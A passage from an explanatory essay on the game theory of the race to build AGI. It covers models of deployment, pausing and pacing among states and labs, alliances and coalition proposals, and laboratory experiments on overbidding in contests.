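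Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war discourages a first strike. His formula for the standoff is the same as the one for how large the prize must be for a state to gain by deploying AGI. If each state trusted the other to hold back, the same deterrent would apply to AGI.

Verification could provide some of that trust. Tan agrees that a state would have time to be careful if it could confirm that its rival is far from AGI. But he warns that a lagging state may rush to deploy an unsafe system first if it sees that its rival is about to succeed.

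### When holding back avoids the danger

In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety, and one of them is certain to build AGI first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by a shared amount, c.

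Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. Countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first, but a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 30 percent chance. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| c = 10: baseline pace | 60 | 34 |
| c = 10: accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| c = 30: baseline pace | 60 | 14 |
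| c = 30: accelerate | 46 | 30 |

When c is 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. When c is 30, each country does best to match its rival, so the race is a coordination game in which both holding back and both accelerating are equilibria. The change happens at c = 16, which is the increase in the chance of being first (20 percentage points) times the extra value of being first (80).

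The last column shows Tan's cancellation, since accelerating against a rival that accelerates is better by 16 at either value of c because the country incurs c whatever it does. In the RAND model, though, two countries avoid c if both hold back, whereas Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. He says the models differ because RAND describes a choice before the race begins and he describes a race already under way, but a state can be racing without being about to deploy.

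Both results also depend on the danger being the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues note that the danger might grow if both accelerated. If c were 30 with one country accelerating and 50 with two, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated, with a payoff of 14 rather than 10.

In another version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn money from less advanced AI in the meantime. Suppose each country chooses one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, both can hold back even with c at 10, as long as doing so earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be at least 6. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close.

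*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post from 2026, makes a similar argument about the choice between building superintelligence and pausing. A mutual pause is an equilibrium if the risk of catastrophe is more than V/(V + D). If the prize V is 10 and the harm from ruin D is 100, this threshold is about 9 percent, far below the 40 percent risk in the earlier example. The harm from losing to a rival doesn't affect the threshold, but it affects how confident a state must be that its rival will pause too.

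## Waiting for the rival to stop first

In a war of attrition, each player wants the rival to give up first, the opposite of a preemption game, where players rush to move before their rivals. Developers could be in a war of attrition if they would all like the race to end but would each prefer to be the last to stop.

### Why the players quit at random

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100. Each spends 5 a month while both stay in, and when one quits, the other wins. Staying another month costs a developer 5 and wins it 100 if its rival quits during that month. A developer is willing to pick its quitting date at random only if the cost equals the expected gain, so its rival must quit at a rate of 5/100, or 5 percent a month.

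If both quit at that rate, the contest ends at a rate of 10 percent a month and lasts ten months on average. Together the two spend an average of 2 × 5 × 10 = 100, the full value of the prize, as two equal bidders do in an all-pay auction. Each has an even chance of winning 100 and spends 50 on average, so neither expects a profit.

About 14 percent of these contests last more than 20 months, and by then each player has spent more than the prize is worth. Staying in can still make sense, because the next month costs 5 and brings the same chance of winning as each earlier month.

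The game also has lopsided equilibria. If A is sure that B will never quit, A should quit at once, and B then wins without having to wait. A developer in a war of attrition therefore benefits from convincing its rival that it will never quit.

### How it differs from an all-pay auction

In *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, Krishna and Morgan (1997) treat the war of attrition as an auction in which each player's bid is the most it will spend before quitting. Losers pay their own bids in both games. The winner of an all-pay auction also pays its own bid, but the winner of a war of attrition pays only the second-highest bid, because its spending stops when its last rival quits.

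This makes players willing to bid much more. Suppose each of two players knows what the prize is worth to itself, but knows only that its rival's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Krishna and Morgan's formulas give these bids:

| Value to the player | Bid in an all-pay auction | Bid in a war of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 19.3 |
| 90 | 40.5 | 140.3 |
| 99 | 49.0 | 361.5 |

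A player who values the prize at 90 is prepared to spend up to 140, but rarely has to because most rivals quit long before that. Average total spending is 33.3 in both games.

Krishna and Morgan show that players spend more on average in the war of attrition than in the all-pay auction if a high estimate of the prize's value by one player makes a high estimate by the other more likely, provided that this link isn't too strong. AI developers' estimates of what AGI would be worth are probably linked, since they see much of the same evidence. Developers who watch each other and decide when to quit could therefore use up more of the prize's value than if they fixed their budgets in advance.

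### More than two players

*The Generalized War of Attrition* (Klemperer and Bulow, 1999) allows any number of firms and prizes. If firms stop paying when they quit, firms quit immediately until only one more remains than there are prizes. With five firms and one prize, the three that value the prize least leave at once, and the other two keep competing until one quits. A firm next in line to quit gains nothing by waiting for another to leave, because it would then be the weakest of those remaining and would have to quit anyway.

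The result changes if firms keep paying after they give up, as when an industry loses money until everyone agrees on a technical standard. Each firm's quitting time then doesn't depend on how many surplus firms there are or on what the others do.

AI developers fall between these two cases. A developer that quits stops paying for research but is still exposed to any catastrophe its rivals cause.

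### When firms would rather stop together

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* adds that danger. In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would support a joint pause. The paper examines why such a pause is so hard to arrange and what arranging one would require.

In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until they stop permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While at least one firm is still advancing, disaster strikes at a rate λ that depends on the more advanced technology. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

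A firm that advances a little further raises all its future profits by some percentage, but also risks losing all of them. It should therefore continue as long as its profits grow faster than λ. Let m(x, y) be the rate at which advancing raises a firm's profit when its own technology is at x and its rival's has stopped at y. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the final frontier lies between two points:

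- The floor is the first t at which m(t, 0) ≤ λ(t). A monopolist, whose rival never left the starting point, would stop there.
- The ceiling is the first t at which m(t, t) ≤ λ(t). A firm would stop there if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop.

The floor holds because the model assumes that a rival's progress never lowers the percentage gain a firm gets from its own progress. The last firm still advancing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

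The argument for the ceiling starts with a firm whose rival has already stopped. At the ceiling, that firm will stop too, because the danger outweighs the growth in its profits. So if both firms reach the ceiling, either can end the race by stopping, since the other will see this and stop as well. Continuing would be worse, because its rival's technology would also advance and the danger would go on. Both firms know this, so neither goes past the ceiling.

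### Two firms cutting their costs

In one of the paper's examples, two firms sell the same product and use the technology to make it more cheaply. The price is 5 minus the total quantity sold. Each firm's cost per unit, c, starts at 1 and falls to e^(−t) after t units of time. When each firm chooses its best quantity, its profit is (5 − 2c + c′)²/9, where c′ is its rival's cost. Advancing therefore raises its profit at a rate of

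4c / (5 − 2c + c′)

The disaster rate stays at 0.5. A monopolist in the paper's sense faces a rival whose cost is fixed at 1. It stops at the floor, where 4c/(6 − 2c) = 0.5, which gives c = 0.6 and t = 0.511. At the ceiling the firms have equal costs, so 4c/(5 − c) = 0.5, which gives c = 0.556 and t = 0.588. The chance of disaster is 22.5 percent if the frontier stops at the floor and 25.5 percent if it stops at the ceiling.

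The range is narrow, but even its low end is further than the firms would choose to go together. When both cut costs, each one's profit grows at only 2c/(5 − c), because the other's progress hurts it. That rate starts at 0.5 and then falls, so it never exceeds the danger. Two firms that could make a binding agreement would do best not to start. So the enforceable agreement that Amodei thought would be very hard to get is worth having even between firms that trust and can observe each other.

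### When news of a stop travels slowly

The ceiling depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. To study delay, Fudenberg and Koh use an example in which firms that could see each other would stop immediately. If the unit of time is a year, advancing raises a firm's profit by 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 25 percent. The disaster rate is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year, and the interest rate is 10 percent.

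A firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current annual profit if both firms stop, 1.18 times if both race until disaster strikes, and 0.74 times if it stops but its rival never does.

Racing until disaster is an equilibrium in this example if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the rival. With a delay that long, the rival has only about a 6 percent chance of finding out before disaster strikes. Survival is so valuable compared with racing that even this small chance makes stopping worth considering.

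With quicker detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would like to stop second, because the second firm keeps advancing until it learns that the other has stopped and so ends up slightly ahead. The firms are therefore in a war of attrition whose prize is this lead, and faster detection makes the prize smaller. In the opening example, reducing the prize from 100 to 1 would shorten the average contest from ten months to three days. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the detection delay.

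### When a firm doubts its rival

A firm may also suspect that its rival is what Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy type", which never stops. A rival that thought the danger was small would behave the same way.

Suppose detection takes two years on average and the other figures stay the same. Each firm's belief about its rival then falls into one of three zones:

- If it puts the chance that its rival is rational below 8.7 percent, racing to ruin is certain. A stop is too likely to go unanswered.
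- Between 8.7 and 17.4 percent, rational firms may all stop at once or all race to ruin. Each is willing to stop on a date when it expects a rational rival to stop too, but neither will go first.
- Above 17.4 percent, stopping first is better than racing forever, so racing to ruin becomes unlikely. If each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 percent.

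These thresholds are low because racing is so deadly in the example. If the disaster rate were 0.6 instead of 1 and detection took a year, the level of trust needed to avoid certain ruin would rise from 11 percent to about 25 percent.

A reputation for never quitting, which wins an ordinary war of attrition, is therefore disastrous here. A firm convinced that its rival will never stop has no reason to stop either, because by stopping it would give up its own growth without ending the danger.

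### Why faster detection can make stopping harder

The next table gives the value of four plans, as multiples of current annual profit, assuming each firm thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that its rival is rational.

| Average delay | Stop on a date when a rational rival also stops | Race past that date until the rival is known to have stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race forever |
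|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.67 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.67 | 1.87 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

A joint stop can work with a two-year delay, because if one firm has stopped, a rival that kept racing until it had proof would spend too long in danger.

With a one-year delay, the losses from waiting for proof that the rival has stopped are small enough to make waiting the better plan. But if both firms wait, neither stops and no proof arrives. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both firms keep racing, which ends in ruin. With a six-month delay, stopping first is better than racing, because a rational rival would find out and follow soon enough.

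Better monitoring could therefore worsen outcomes before improving them, but only when trust is low. If there is a 50% chance that the rival is rational, stopping first is better than racing at all three delays.

### If the danger outlasts the race

So far, the danger has ended when both firms stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that stays at whatever level the technology has reached. Stopping then prevents only further increases, so a firm stops when its profits grow no faster than

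λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ′ is the rate at which the danger is rising and r is the interest rate. A severe danger that has stopped rising therefore can't end the race. In the cost-cutting example, where the disaster rate is constant, the firms would never stop. A higher level of danger even prolongs the race, because firms that expect to be ruined anyway have less to protect.

Stopping might also be reversible. The argument for the ceiling then fails, because a firm that stops can't be sure its rival will stay stopped. But the threat to start again could persuade firms to stop before the ceiling.

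### When safety is catching up

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier, meaning to slow capabilities progress so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The same month, Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paper on when profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily.

Firms in this model can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances on its own at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, disaster strikes at a rate that may rise with the gap between capability and safety, and pausing doesn't remove the danger until safety catches up.

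Two firms at the safety level can each race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety does. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at a rate of 40 percent a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowers that profit at a rate of 20 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed (g = 1/2). If both firms race, their profits grow at 20 percent a year. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at 10 percent with no risk of disaster. If the disaster rate from racing is below 10 percent a year, both firms therefore do better by racing together, and lasting restraint isn't an equilibrium.

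Racing is not an equilibrium when the disaster rate is above 20 percent. A firm slightly ahead of a racing rival loses 20 points of growth by slowing to the pace of safety, but it avoids the danger until the rival catches up. Between 10 and 20 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race would only waste its lead by slowing down.

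The table shows how the two cutoffs change with the speed of safety, assuming the disaster rate is the same at any distance above the safety level.

| Speed of safety, as a share of full speed | Racing only, if the disaster rate is below | Pacing only, if the disaster rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 75% | 5% | 10% |

Faster safety research encourages restraint because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. But if the danger instead rises from zero in proportion to the gap, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can.

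Pacing is also harder to start once firms are far ahead of safety. With g at one half, a disaster rate of 15 percent and an interest rate of 30 percent, two firms that are level with each other will pause if safety can catch up within about a year. If it would take longer, they race, because pausing would sacrifice too much growth and leave them in danger for too long. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait.

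Cooperation between firms isn't necessarily safe either. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case in which the two firms do better by taking turns racing ahead of safety than by pacing. Each firm puts up with the other's risky turn because its own will follow.

### Hidden models

Developers often have models they haven't released. In an extension of the same paper, a model stays hidden for a fixed time before it is deployed, and only deployed models create profit or risk. A firm can then break the agreed pace and build a lead before its rival finds out.

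In the example where g is one half, firms can sustain joint pacing despite a delay of up to about three years if the disaster rate is 15 percent, about 13 months if it is 12 percent, and about six months if it is 11 percent. Above 20 percent, they can sustain it despite any delay, because each firm would keep pace with safety whatever its rival did. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on internal progress.

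Faster detection always helps here, unlike in the example with little trust. One difference is that firms here detect when a rival speeds up, so they can respond to cheating, which makes it less attractive. In the example with little trust, they detect when a rival has stopped, which can tempt a firm to keep racing until it learns that its rival has done so. A monitoring scheme that checks internal progress against an agreed pace may therefore be safer than one that only confirms a pause after it has begun.

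### Why danger restrains these firms

In Tan's model, the loss from a shared catastrophe cancels out of a state's decision, because the rival is about to deploy anyway and holding back doesn't make anyone safer. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops at the ceiling leads its rival to stop, so stopping removes the danger. If the rival is unlikely to notice or respond, the firm is in much the same position as Tan's states, and its only reason to stop is the small chance that the rival will stop too.

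The firms also have existing profits to protect, and each step forward increases them only gradually. In Tan's model, by contrast, a state that never deploys wins nothing. The firms' restraint could disappear if one step towards AGI brought an enormous prize. A firm that expected its next step to multiply its profits by ten, and cared only about its average profit, would take that step even at an 89 percent risk of ruin.

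## Alliances and groups of contestants

States could build AGI together, and labs could merge their projects or pool their chips. In a group contest, each member chooses its own effort, and the group's chance of winning depends on the members' total. Each member's effort benefits the whole group, so each is tempted to free-ride by leaving the effort to the others. How much this weakens the group depends largely on whether its members must divide the prize.

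### When every member enjoys the whole prize

Some prizes benefit every member of an alliance in full. If winning the race protected the members from domination by a rival, adding another ally wouldn't reduce that protection.

Suppose two groups compete in a Tullock contest with r = 1, and a win is worth 100 to each member of the winning group. A member deciding whether to spend another unit weighs that unit against 100 times the increase in the group's chance of winning, as a lone developer would. Each group therefore spends 25 in total, whether it has one member or ten. *Rent-seeking for pure public goods* (Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg, 1990) shows that group size need not change total effort.

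Ten members who could make a binding agreement would spend far more than they would without one, because a win is worth 1,000 to them together. Against a lone rival, they would spend 82.6 and win 91 percent of the time instead of half the time.

If an alliance's members value winning differently, only the one who values it most contributes, as Baik showed in 1993. Suppose three allies value winning at 60, 50 and 40, and their rival values it at 100. The first ally spends until one more unit of spending would raise its expected winnings by 1. That unit would be worth only 0.83 to the second ally and 0.67 to the third, so they spend nothing. The alliance therefore spends 14.1, the same as the first ally would alone, against the rival's 23.4, and wins 37.5 percent of the time. If the three acted as one contestant with a prize of 150, they would spend 36 against the rival's 24 and win 60 percent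 of the time.

### When the allies have to divide it

Commercial profits are different, because a dollar paid to one ally can't go to another. Suppose A, B and C all want a prize of 100, and A and B form an alliance that will split it equally. Either ally now gets only half of what its spending wins, so together they behave like one contestant who values the prize at 50. The alliance spends

50² × 100 / 150² = 11.1

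and C spends 50 × 100² / 150² = 22.2. The alliance wins one time in three.

| | A and B spend | C spends | A or B wins | A and B each expect | C expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three compete separately | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67% | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Allies agree on their effort and split the prize | 25 | 25 | 50% | 12.5 | 25 |
| Allies choose their own effort and split the prize | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33% | 11.1 | 44.4 |
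| Allies will fight over the prize if they win | 4 | 16 | 20% | 3 | 64 |

*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) gives the formulas behind the last two rows. In the last row, A and B can't commit to sharing. If they beat C, they fight a second contest in which each spends 25, so beating C is worth only 25 to each.

The alliance mostly helps C. When A and B free-ride, their expected payoffs are the same as if they had competed separately, while C's quadruples. Even if A and B agree on how much effort to make, C gains far more from the alliance than they do.

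### Rewarding effort

Allies can reduce free-riding by giving more of the prize to whoever contributed more. *Collective Rent Dissipation* (Nitzan 1991) studies rules that divide part of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to effort. If A and B divide half the prize by effort, they spend 25 between them, the amount they would have agreed on, and each expects 12.5. If they divide all of it by effort, they spend 44.4, the same as they would if they competed separately, and the alliance gains them nothing. The allies therefore do best when they divide only part of the prize by effort.

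Such a rule requires the allies to measure one another's effort. That is easy for money and feasible for chips, but hard for research ideas.

Free-riding also matters less when each additional unit of effort is harder for a member than the last. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups pursue their interests less effectively than small ones. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, point out that this fits badly with the old advice to divide and conquer, since dividing an enemy would make it more effective. They show that Olson's conclusion depends on every unit of effort being equally hard. If effort gets harder as a member does more, two allies who share the work can bear less total strain than one rival who does the same amount alone.

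In the example with an equal split, the alliance wins 33 percent of the time when unit costs are constant, 50 percent when total cost rises with the square of effort, and 56 percent when it rises with the cube. If all members enjoy the prize in full, ten allies whose costs rise with the square of effort would beat a lone rival 76 percent of the time. AI developers' unit costs probably rise with effort, at least over a year or two, because chips and experienced researchers are scarce.

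A better chance of winning doesn't make the members better off, though. Esteban and Ray prove that when a group has to divide the whole prize, each member of a larger group expects less than each member of a smaller one. With squared costs, A and B even do slightly worse as allies than they would separately.

### Why alliances form anyway

Alliances are common in wars, lobbying and research, even though free-riding and the prospect of a fight among the allies over the prize should make them rare. Economists call this the alliance formation puzzle.

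One explanation for alliances is that contestants have limited budgets. Konrad and Kovenock, in *The Alliance Formation Puzzle and Capacity Constraints*, show that limits of intermediate size can make an alliance worthwhile. For example, suppose A, B and C compete for 100 in an all-pay auction and none can spend more than 20 in any one contest. If they compete separately, all three spend 20 and each expects to gain 13.3. If A and B form an alliance, they can be sure of beating C by spending slightly more than 20 between them, or about 10 each. Even if they then fight each other for the prize, each spends another 20 for an even chance at 100, so each expects to gain about 20 overall. Without the limits, that fight would use up the whole prize, and A and B would have no reason to form an alliance.

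Allies may also need one another's contributions. *Sequential formation of alliances in survival contests* finds that if members' efforts strongly complement each other, exactly two alliances form in its model, the larger one first. It contrasts this with a 2006 result by Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran, in which everyone joins a single alliance if the prize is divisible and a binding contract rules out a later fight.

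An alliance of everyone ends the contest, so A, B and C would each get 33.3 and spend nothing. Whether C gains by leaving depends on what A and B would do next. If they would stay allied but free-ride on each other, C could expect 44.4 and should leave. If they would coordinate their effort, C could expect only 25, and if they would separate, only 11.1, so in either case C stays.

### Allies in the laboratory

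People free-ride on their allies much less than the theory predicts. Ke, Konrad and Morath had 240 students in Munich play for 12 rounds, most of them in a contest between two allies and a lone rival. The players kept their roles but changed partners and opponents at random, and allies couldn't talk to each other. In one version, winning allies split the prize equally, and in another they fought over it. The table shows average spending in the last six rounds, rescaled to a prize of 100.

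| | Predicted: allies together, rival | Actual: allies together, rival |
|---|---|---|
| Allies split the prize | 11, 22 | 33, 31 |
| Allies fight over the prize | 4, 16 | 30, 37 |

People often overspend in contests. When the allies were to split the prize, they spent three times the predicted amount, while their lone rivals spent 1.4 times the predicted amount. The prospect of fighting each other for the prize instead was predicted to cut the allies' spending by almost two-thirds, but it had no statistically significant effect.

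Former allies spent 76 percent of the prize fighting each other, not significantly less than the 80 percent spent by pairs of strangers in the same contest. Expecting a gentle partner therefore doesn't explain why allies spent heavily at first. Ke and colleagues suggest that players may enjoy winning for its own sake, or may be trying to intimidate the ally they will have to fight. Some did try to free-ride. Afterwards, 48 percent of allies who faced a fight said they had tried to spend less than their partner, compared with about 32 percent of those who would share the prize.

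Groups also overspent in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010). They spent substantially more than individuals, and even more when members could punish one another, although in theory neither group size nor punishment should have affected spending.

These results make it risky to assume that free-riding would slow an AGI coalition, though a treasury asked for hundreds of billions may contribute less readily than a student playing for a few euros. How allies come together and divide the prize also matters. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) found that players who chose their alliance free-rode less than those placed in one, but that players committed to high effort preferred to stand alone. *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2013), by the same three economists as *Brothers in arms*, found that an unequal division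 made victorious allies more likely to fight each other, and that expecting a fight did make an alliance less successful against its enemy.

### Coalitions to build AGI or stop it

The most detailed recent plan for an AGI coalition is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would found a joint project with eight other countries, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and the members would ban frontier training outside it. The US would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive 10 percent, and other members could buy the rest. The plan follows Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to own a global satellite communications system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) uses Intelsat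 to complement the more usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and CERN, because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

Members have to divide a commercial prize, so free-riding should be a serious problem. Forethought's plan addresses this with a contract that requires each founder to invest in proportion to its equity. Protection from a hostile superintelligence, however, would benefit every member in full. If governments cared mostly about this protection, Baik's result suggests that the US would pay for anything the contract didn't cover.

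The plan also tries to prevent a fight over the prize. Every founder's leadership would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, so that the US couldn't simply take it. But the treaty is interim. Its members would settle permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner, and they might spend the intervening years preparing for that negotiation instead of cooperating.

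The US might also prefer to stand alone, like the high-effort players in the experiment. Forethought thinks it could be persuaded to join by shared costs, foreign talent and secure supplies of chips. If not, the countries that make essential chip equipment could threaten to withhold it.

Other proposals use a coalition to change the race or end it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the US and China lead a group of states that stops advancing AI towards superintelligence, and each of the two checks compliance independently. This is close to the alliance of everyone, so its success depends on what a state would expect to gain by leaving. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies admit only AI services that meet verifiable safety standards to their markets. Safety would then help a developer win, but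 each country would be tempted to let in cheaper uncertified services while its partners enforced the rule.

### Whether a coalition makes the race safer

Published contest models support the claim that free-riding weakens an alliance. In the divided-prize example, it halves total spending, from 66.7 to 33.3. The inference that lower spending reduces the danger can easily be wrong, because C's chance of winning doubles. Suppose only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and the risk is 10 percent if A or B wins and 40 percent if C wins. The overall risk is then 20 percent if the three compete separately and 30 percent if A and B form an alliance and free-ride.

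A coalition should also give the shared risk more weight than a single lab would, since it counts the harm its members do to one another. Fudenberg and Koh model firms, not coalitions, but they note that firms would be more willing to pace themselves if they counted losses to the rest of society. Gan's figures give a rough idea of how large the effect might be. One of three evenly matched labs will wait alone for a month only if a month's delay by all three would lower the cumulative hazard by at least 8.25 points. If two of the labs agree to wait together, they remove two-thirds of the hazard that a delay by all three would, instead of one-third, and each loses ground to one rival instead of two. The required reduction then falls to about 2.25 points. Gan doesn't make this calculation, and it assumes that the two labs keep their agreement.

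Pooling compute could make a coalition faster. *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (2026) models partnerships that lower their members' cost of effort. If pooling halved the cost of each unit of research for A and B, together they would do 25 units instead of 11.1, even while free-riding, and C would raise its own research from 22.2 to 25. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, which implies that merging equal firms would shift some of it back to safety. Forethought's project would enlarge the pool, funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to gain a lead long enough to pause for a few months at critical points. Forethought accepts that AGI would come sooner as a result, and worries that bureaucracy could make the project fall behind.

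Cooperation that makes AGI more valuable could also trigger early deployment. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models deals between pairs of racers, including deals to use compute jointly, that multiply AGI's value to both. The model has the same deployment threshold as Tan's. In the earlier example, where AGI had a 60 percent chance of being safe and cost 3 to deploy, each state would deploy once the prize reached 5. A deal that raised the prize from 4 to 6 would give both states a reason to deploy immediately, unless it also bound them to wait or to share the winnings.

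## What people do in laboratory contests

Economists have run contests for real money since the 1980s. In nearly all of them, people bid more than equilibrium theory predicts, as the Munich students did on behalf of their alliances. If AI developers do the same, contest models will underestimate how hard they race.

### A standard experiment

Students sit at computers in small groups. In each round, every player gets an endowment of money and decides how much of it to bid for a prize. A computer draws the winner, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of the group's bids. Players keep what they don't bid, and the experimenter pays them in cash at the end.

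In a 2012 experiment by Price and Sheremeta, groups of four played 30 rounds for a prize of 120, with an endowment of 120 and randomly drawn opponents. The equilibrium bid is 22.5, which would earn each player 7.5 a round on average. Players bid 43.2 on average, or 172.8 per group, so the average player lost 13.2 a round.

Wrong guesses about what rivals will bid can't fully explain this. If the other three bid a total of Y, a player who cares only about average earnings should bid √(120Y) − Y, which is never more than 30. Against three rivals who each bid 43.2, the best bid is zero.

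### How common overbidding is

Economists call this overbidding and measure it as the percentage by which bids exceed the equilibrium. In Price and Sheremeta's experiment, it was 92 percent. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of Tullock contests with r = 1 and found statistically significant overbidding in 28. Median overbidding was 72 percent. In the two exceptions, the endowment was much smaller relative to the prize than in most of the other studies. Sheremeta thinks this can explain why players didn't overbid.

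Sheremeta found that overbidding rises with the number of players and with the endowment's size relative to the prize. For two players with changing opponents and an endowment equal to the prize, his estimates imply overbidding of only about 22 percent, compared with the median of 72 percent. Later work has mostly reused the same data. For example, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments: A Meta-Comment on Cross-Cultural Differences* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2023) re-examined the same 30 experiments, so it is not an independent check on the median.

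People overbid in some kinds of contest but not others. Sheremeta reports that average effort is usually close to the theoretical prediction in rank-order tournaments, where chance adds to or subtracts from each player's effort and the highest result wins.

### Paying twice the prize in an all-pay auction

In *All-pay auctions*, Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006) had 120 economics students bid in fixed groups of 4, 8 or 12. Each student began with 1,000 points, worth about $13.50. In each of ten rounds, the highest bidder won 100 points and everyone paid their bid. The experimenters announced all the bids after each round without naming the bidders.

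In equilibrium, the total bid in a round should average 100 and exceed 100 about half the time. The actual total exceeded 100 in 141 of the 150 rounds. Groups of four bid a total of 250 on average in the first round and 205 in the last. Groups of 12 began at 490 and ended at 240.

By the last round, half the players in groups of eight bid close to nothing, exactly as the theory predicts, and the shares in the other groups were also close to the prediction. The other players bid far too much. The winning bid averaged about 90, when it should have been between 50 and 60, so even the winners made little. Only 4 of the 120 students finished with a profit, and 102 lost money.

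### Bidding for nothing

One explanation is that people enjoy winning for its own sake, which economists call joy of winning. Sheremeta tested this in 2010. Groups of four first played 30 rounds for a prize of 120 and bid 34.1 on average. He then asked them to bid once more, telling them that the prize was zero and that they would have to pay their bids.

More than 40 percent of the players still bid when the prize was worth nothing. Those who bid more in this case had also tended to bid more for the prize of 120, though the correlation was a modest 0.31. Sheremeta lists several later experiments with the same result.

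If joy of winning were the only cause of overbidding, these players, who overbid by 52 percent, would have to value winning at 52 percent more than the prize money, because equilibrium bids are proportional to the prize. The joy would then be worth about 62 points. If all players felt that much joy, each should have bid about 12 points for the prize of zero, but many bid nothing. Either some people enjoy winning much more than others, or they enjoy it less when there is no prize money.

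Sheremeta acknowledges that the test has a weakness, since some players may have bid because the experimenter asked them to or because they were confused. Confused players would probably have overbid in the earlier rounds as well.

### Mistakes, spite and misjudged odds

A player who picks a bid at random will bid half the endowment on average. Larger endowments should therefore raise the bids of confused players, even when nobody should want to bid the full endowment. In 2011, Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, with each player given an endowment of either 60 or 40. The equilibrium bid is 22.5 in both cases. Players with 60 bid 29.3 on average and players with 40 bid 21.0, close to the 30 and 20 expected from random bidding.

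This is good evidence that mistakes matter, but a larger endowment also makes players richer, which may itself lead them to bid more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments: A Comment on the Endowment Effect* (Chowdhury and Moffatt, 2017) reanalyzed the 30 studies and found support for a hump-shaped pattern, in which overbidding rises with the endowment and then falls, although mistakes alone would not produce the fall.

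Mistakes also cost players little in these games. If three rivals make the equilibrium bid of 22.5 for a prize of 120, a player who bids twice as much still earns 3 a round on average, instead of 7.5. A player who sees only wins and losses will be slow to notice the difference. Bids come closer to equilibrium when players share the prize in proportion to their bids, so that payoffs are no longer random and there is no single winner.

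Spite has the same effect on bids as a larger prize. Suppose each of two players would give up 50 cents to make the other a dollar poorer. Winning a prize of 100 also keeps it from the rival, so each player bids as if the prize were worth 150, which raises the bid from 25 to 37.5. Experimenters have found that people who make spiteful choices in a separate task try harder in contests. Overbidding also falls when people play against a computer whose bids they know in advance. Spite could explain this, since there is no one to hurt, but the game is also easier and beating a computer may be less fun.

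People also tend to overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones, but this explains little of the overbidding in small groups. Using a standard estimate of the bias, Sheremeta calculates that two players competing for a prize of 100 would bid 13 each instead of 25. The bias raises bids only when there are many players, and even with 15 players the increase is small, from about 6 to 7. Dislike of risk and of losses both lower bids, so they can't explain overbidding either.

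Most likely, several of these causes operate together. Sheremeta leaves open which matters most, and the existing experiments don't separate them cleanly.

### Experience, group size and inequality

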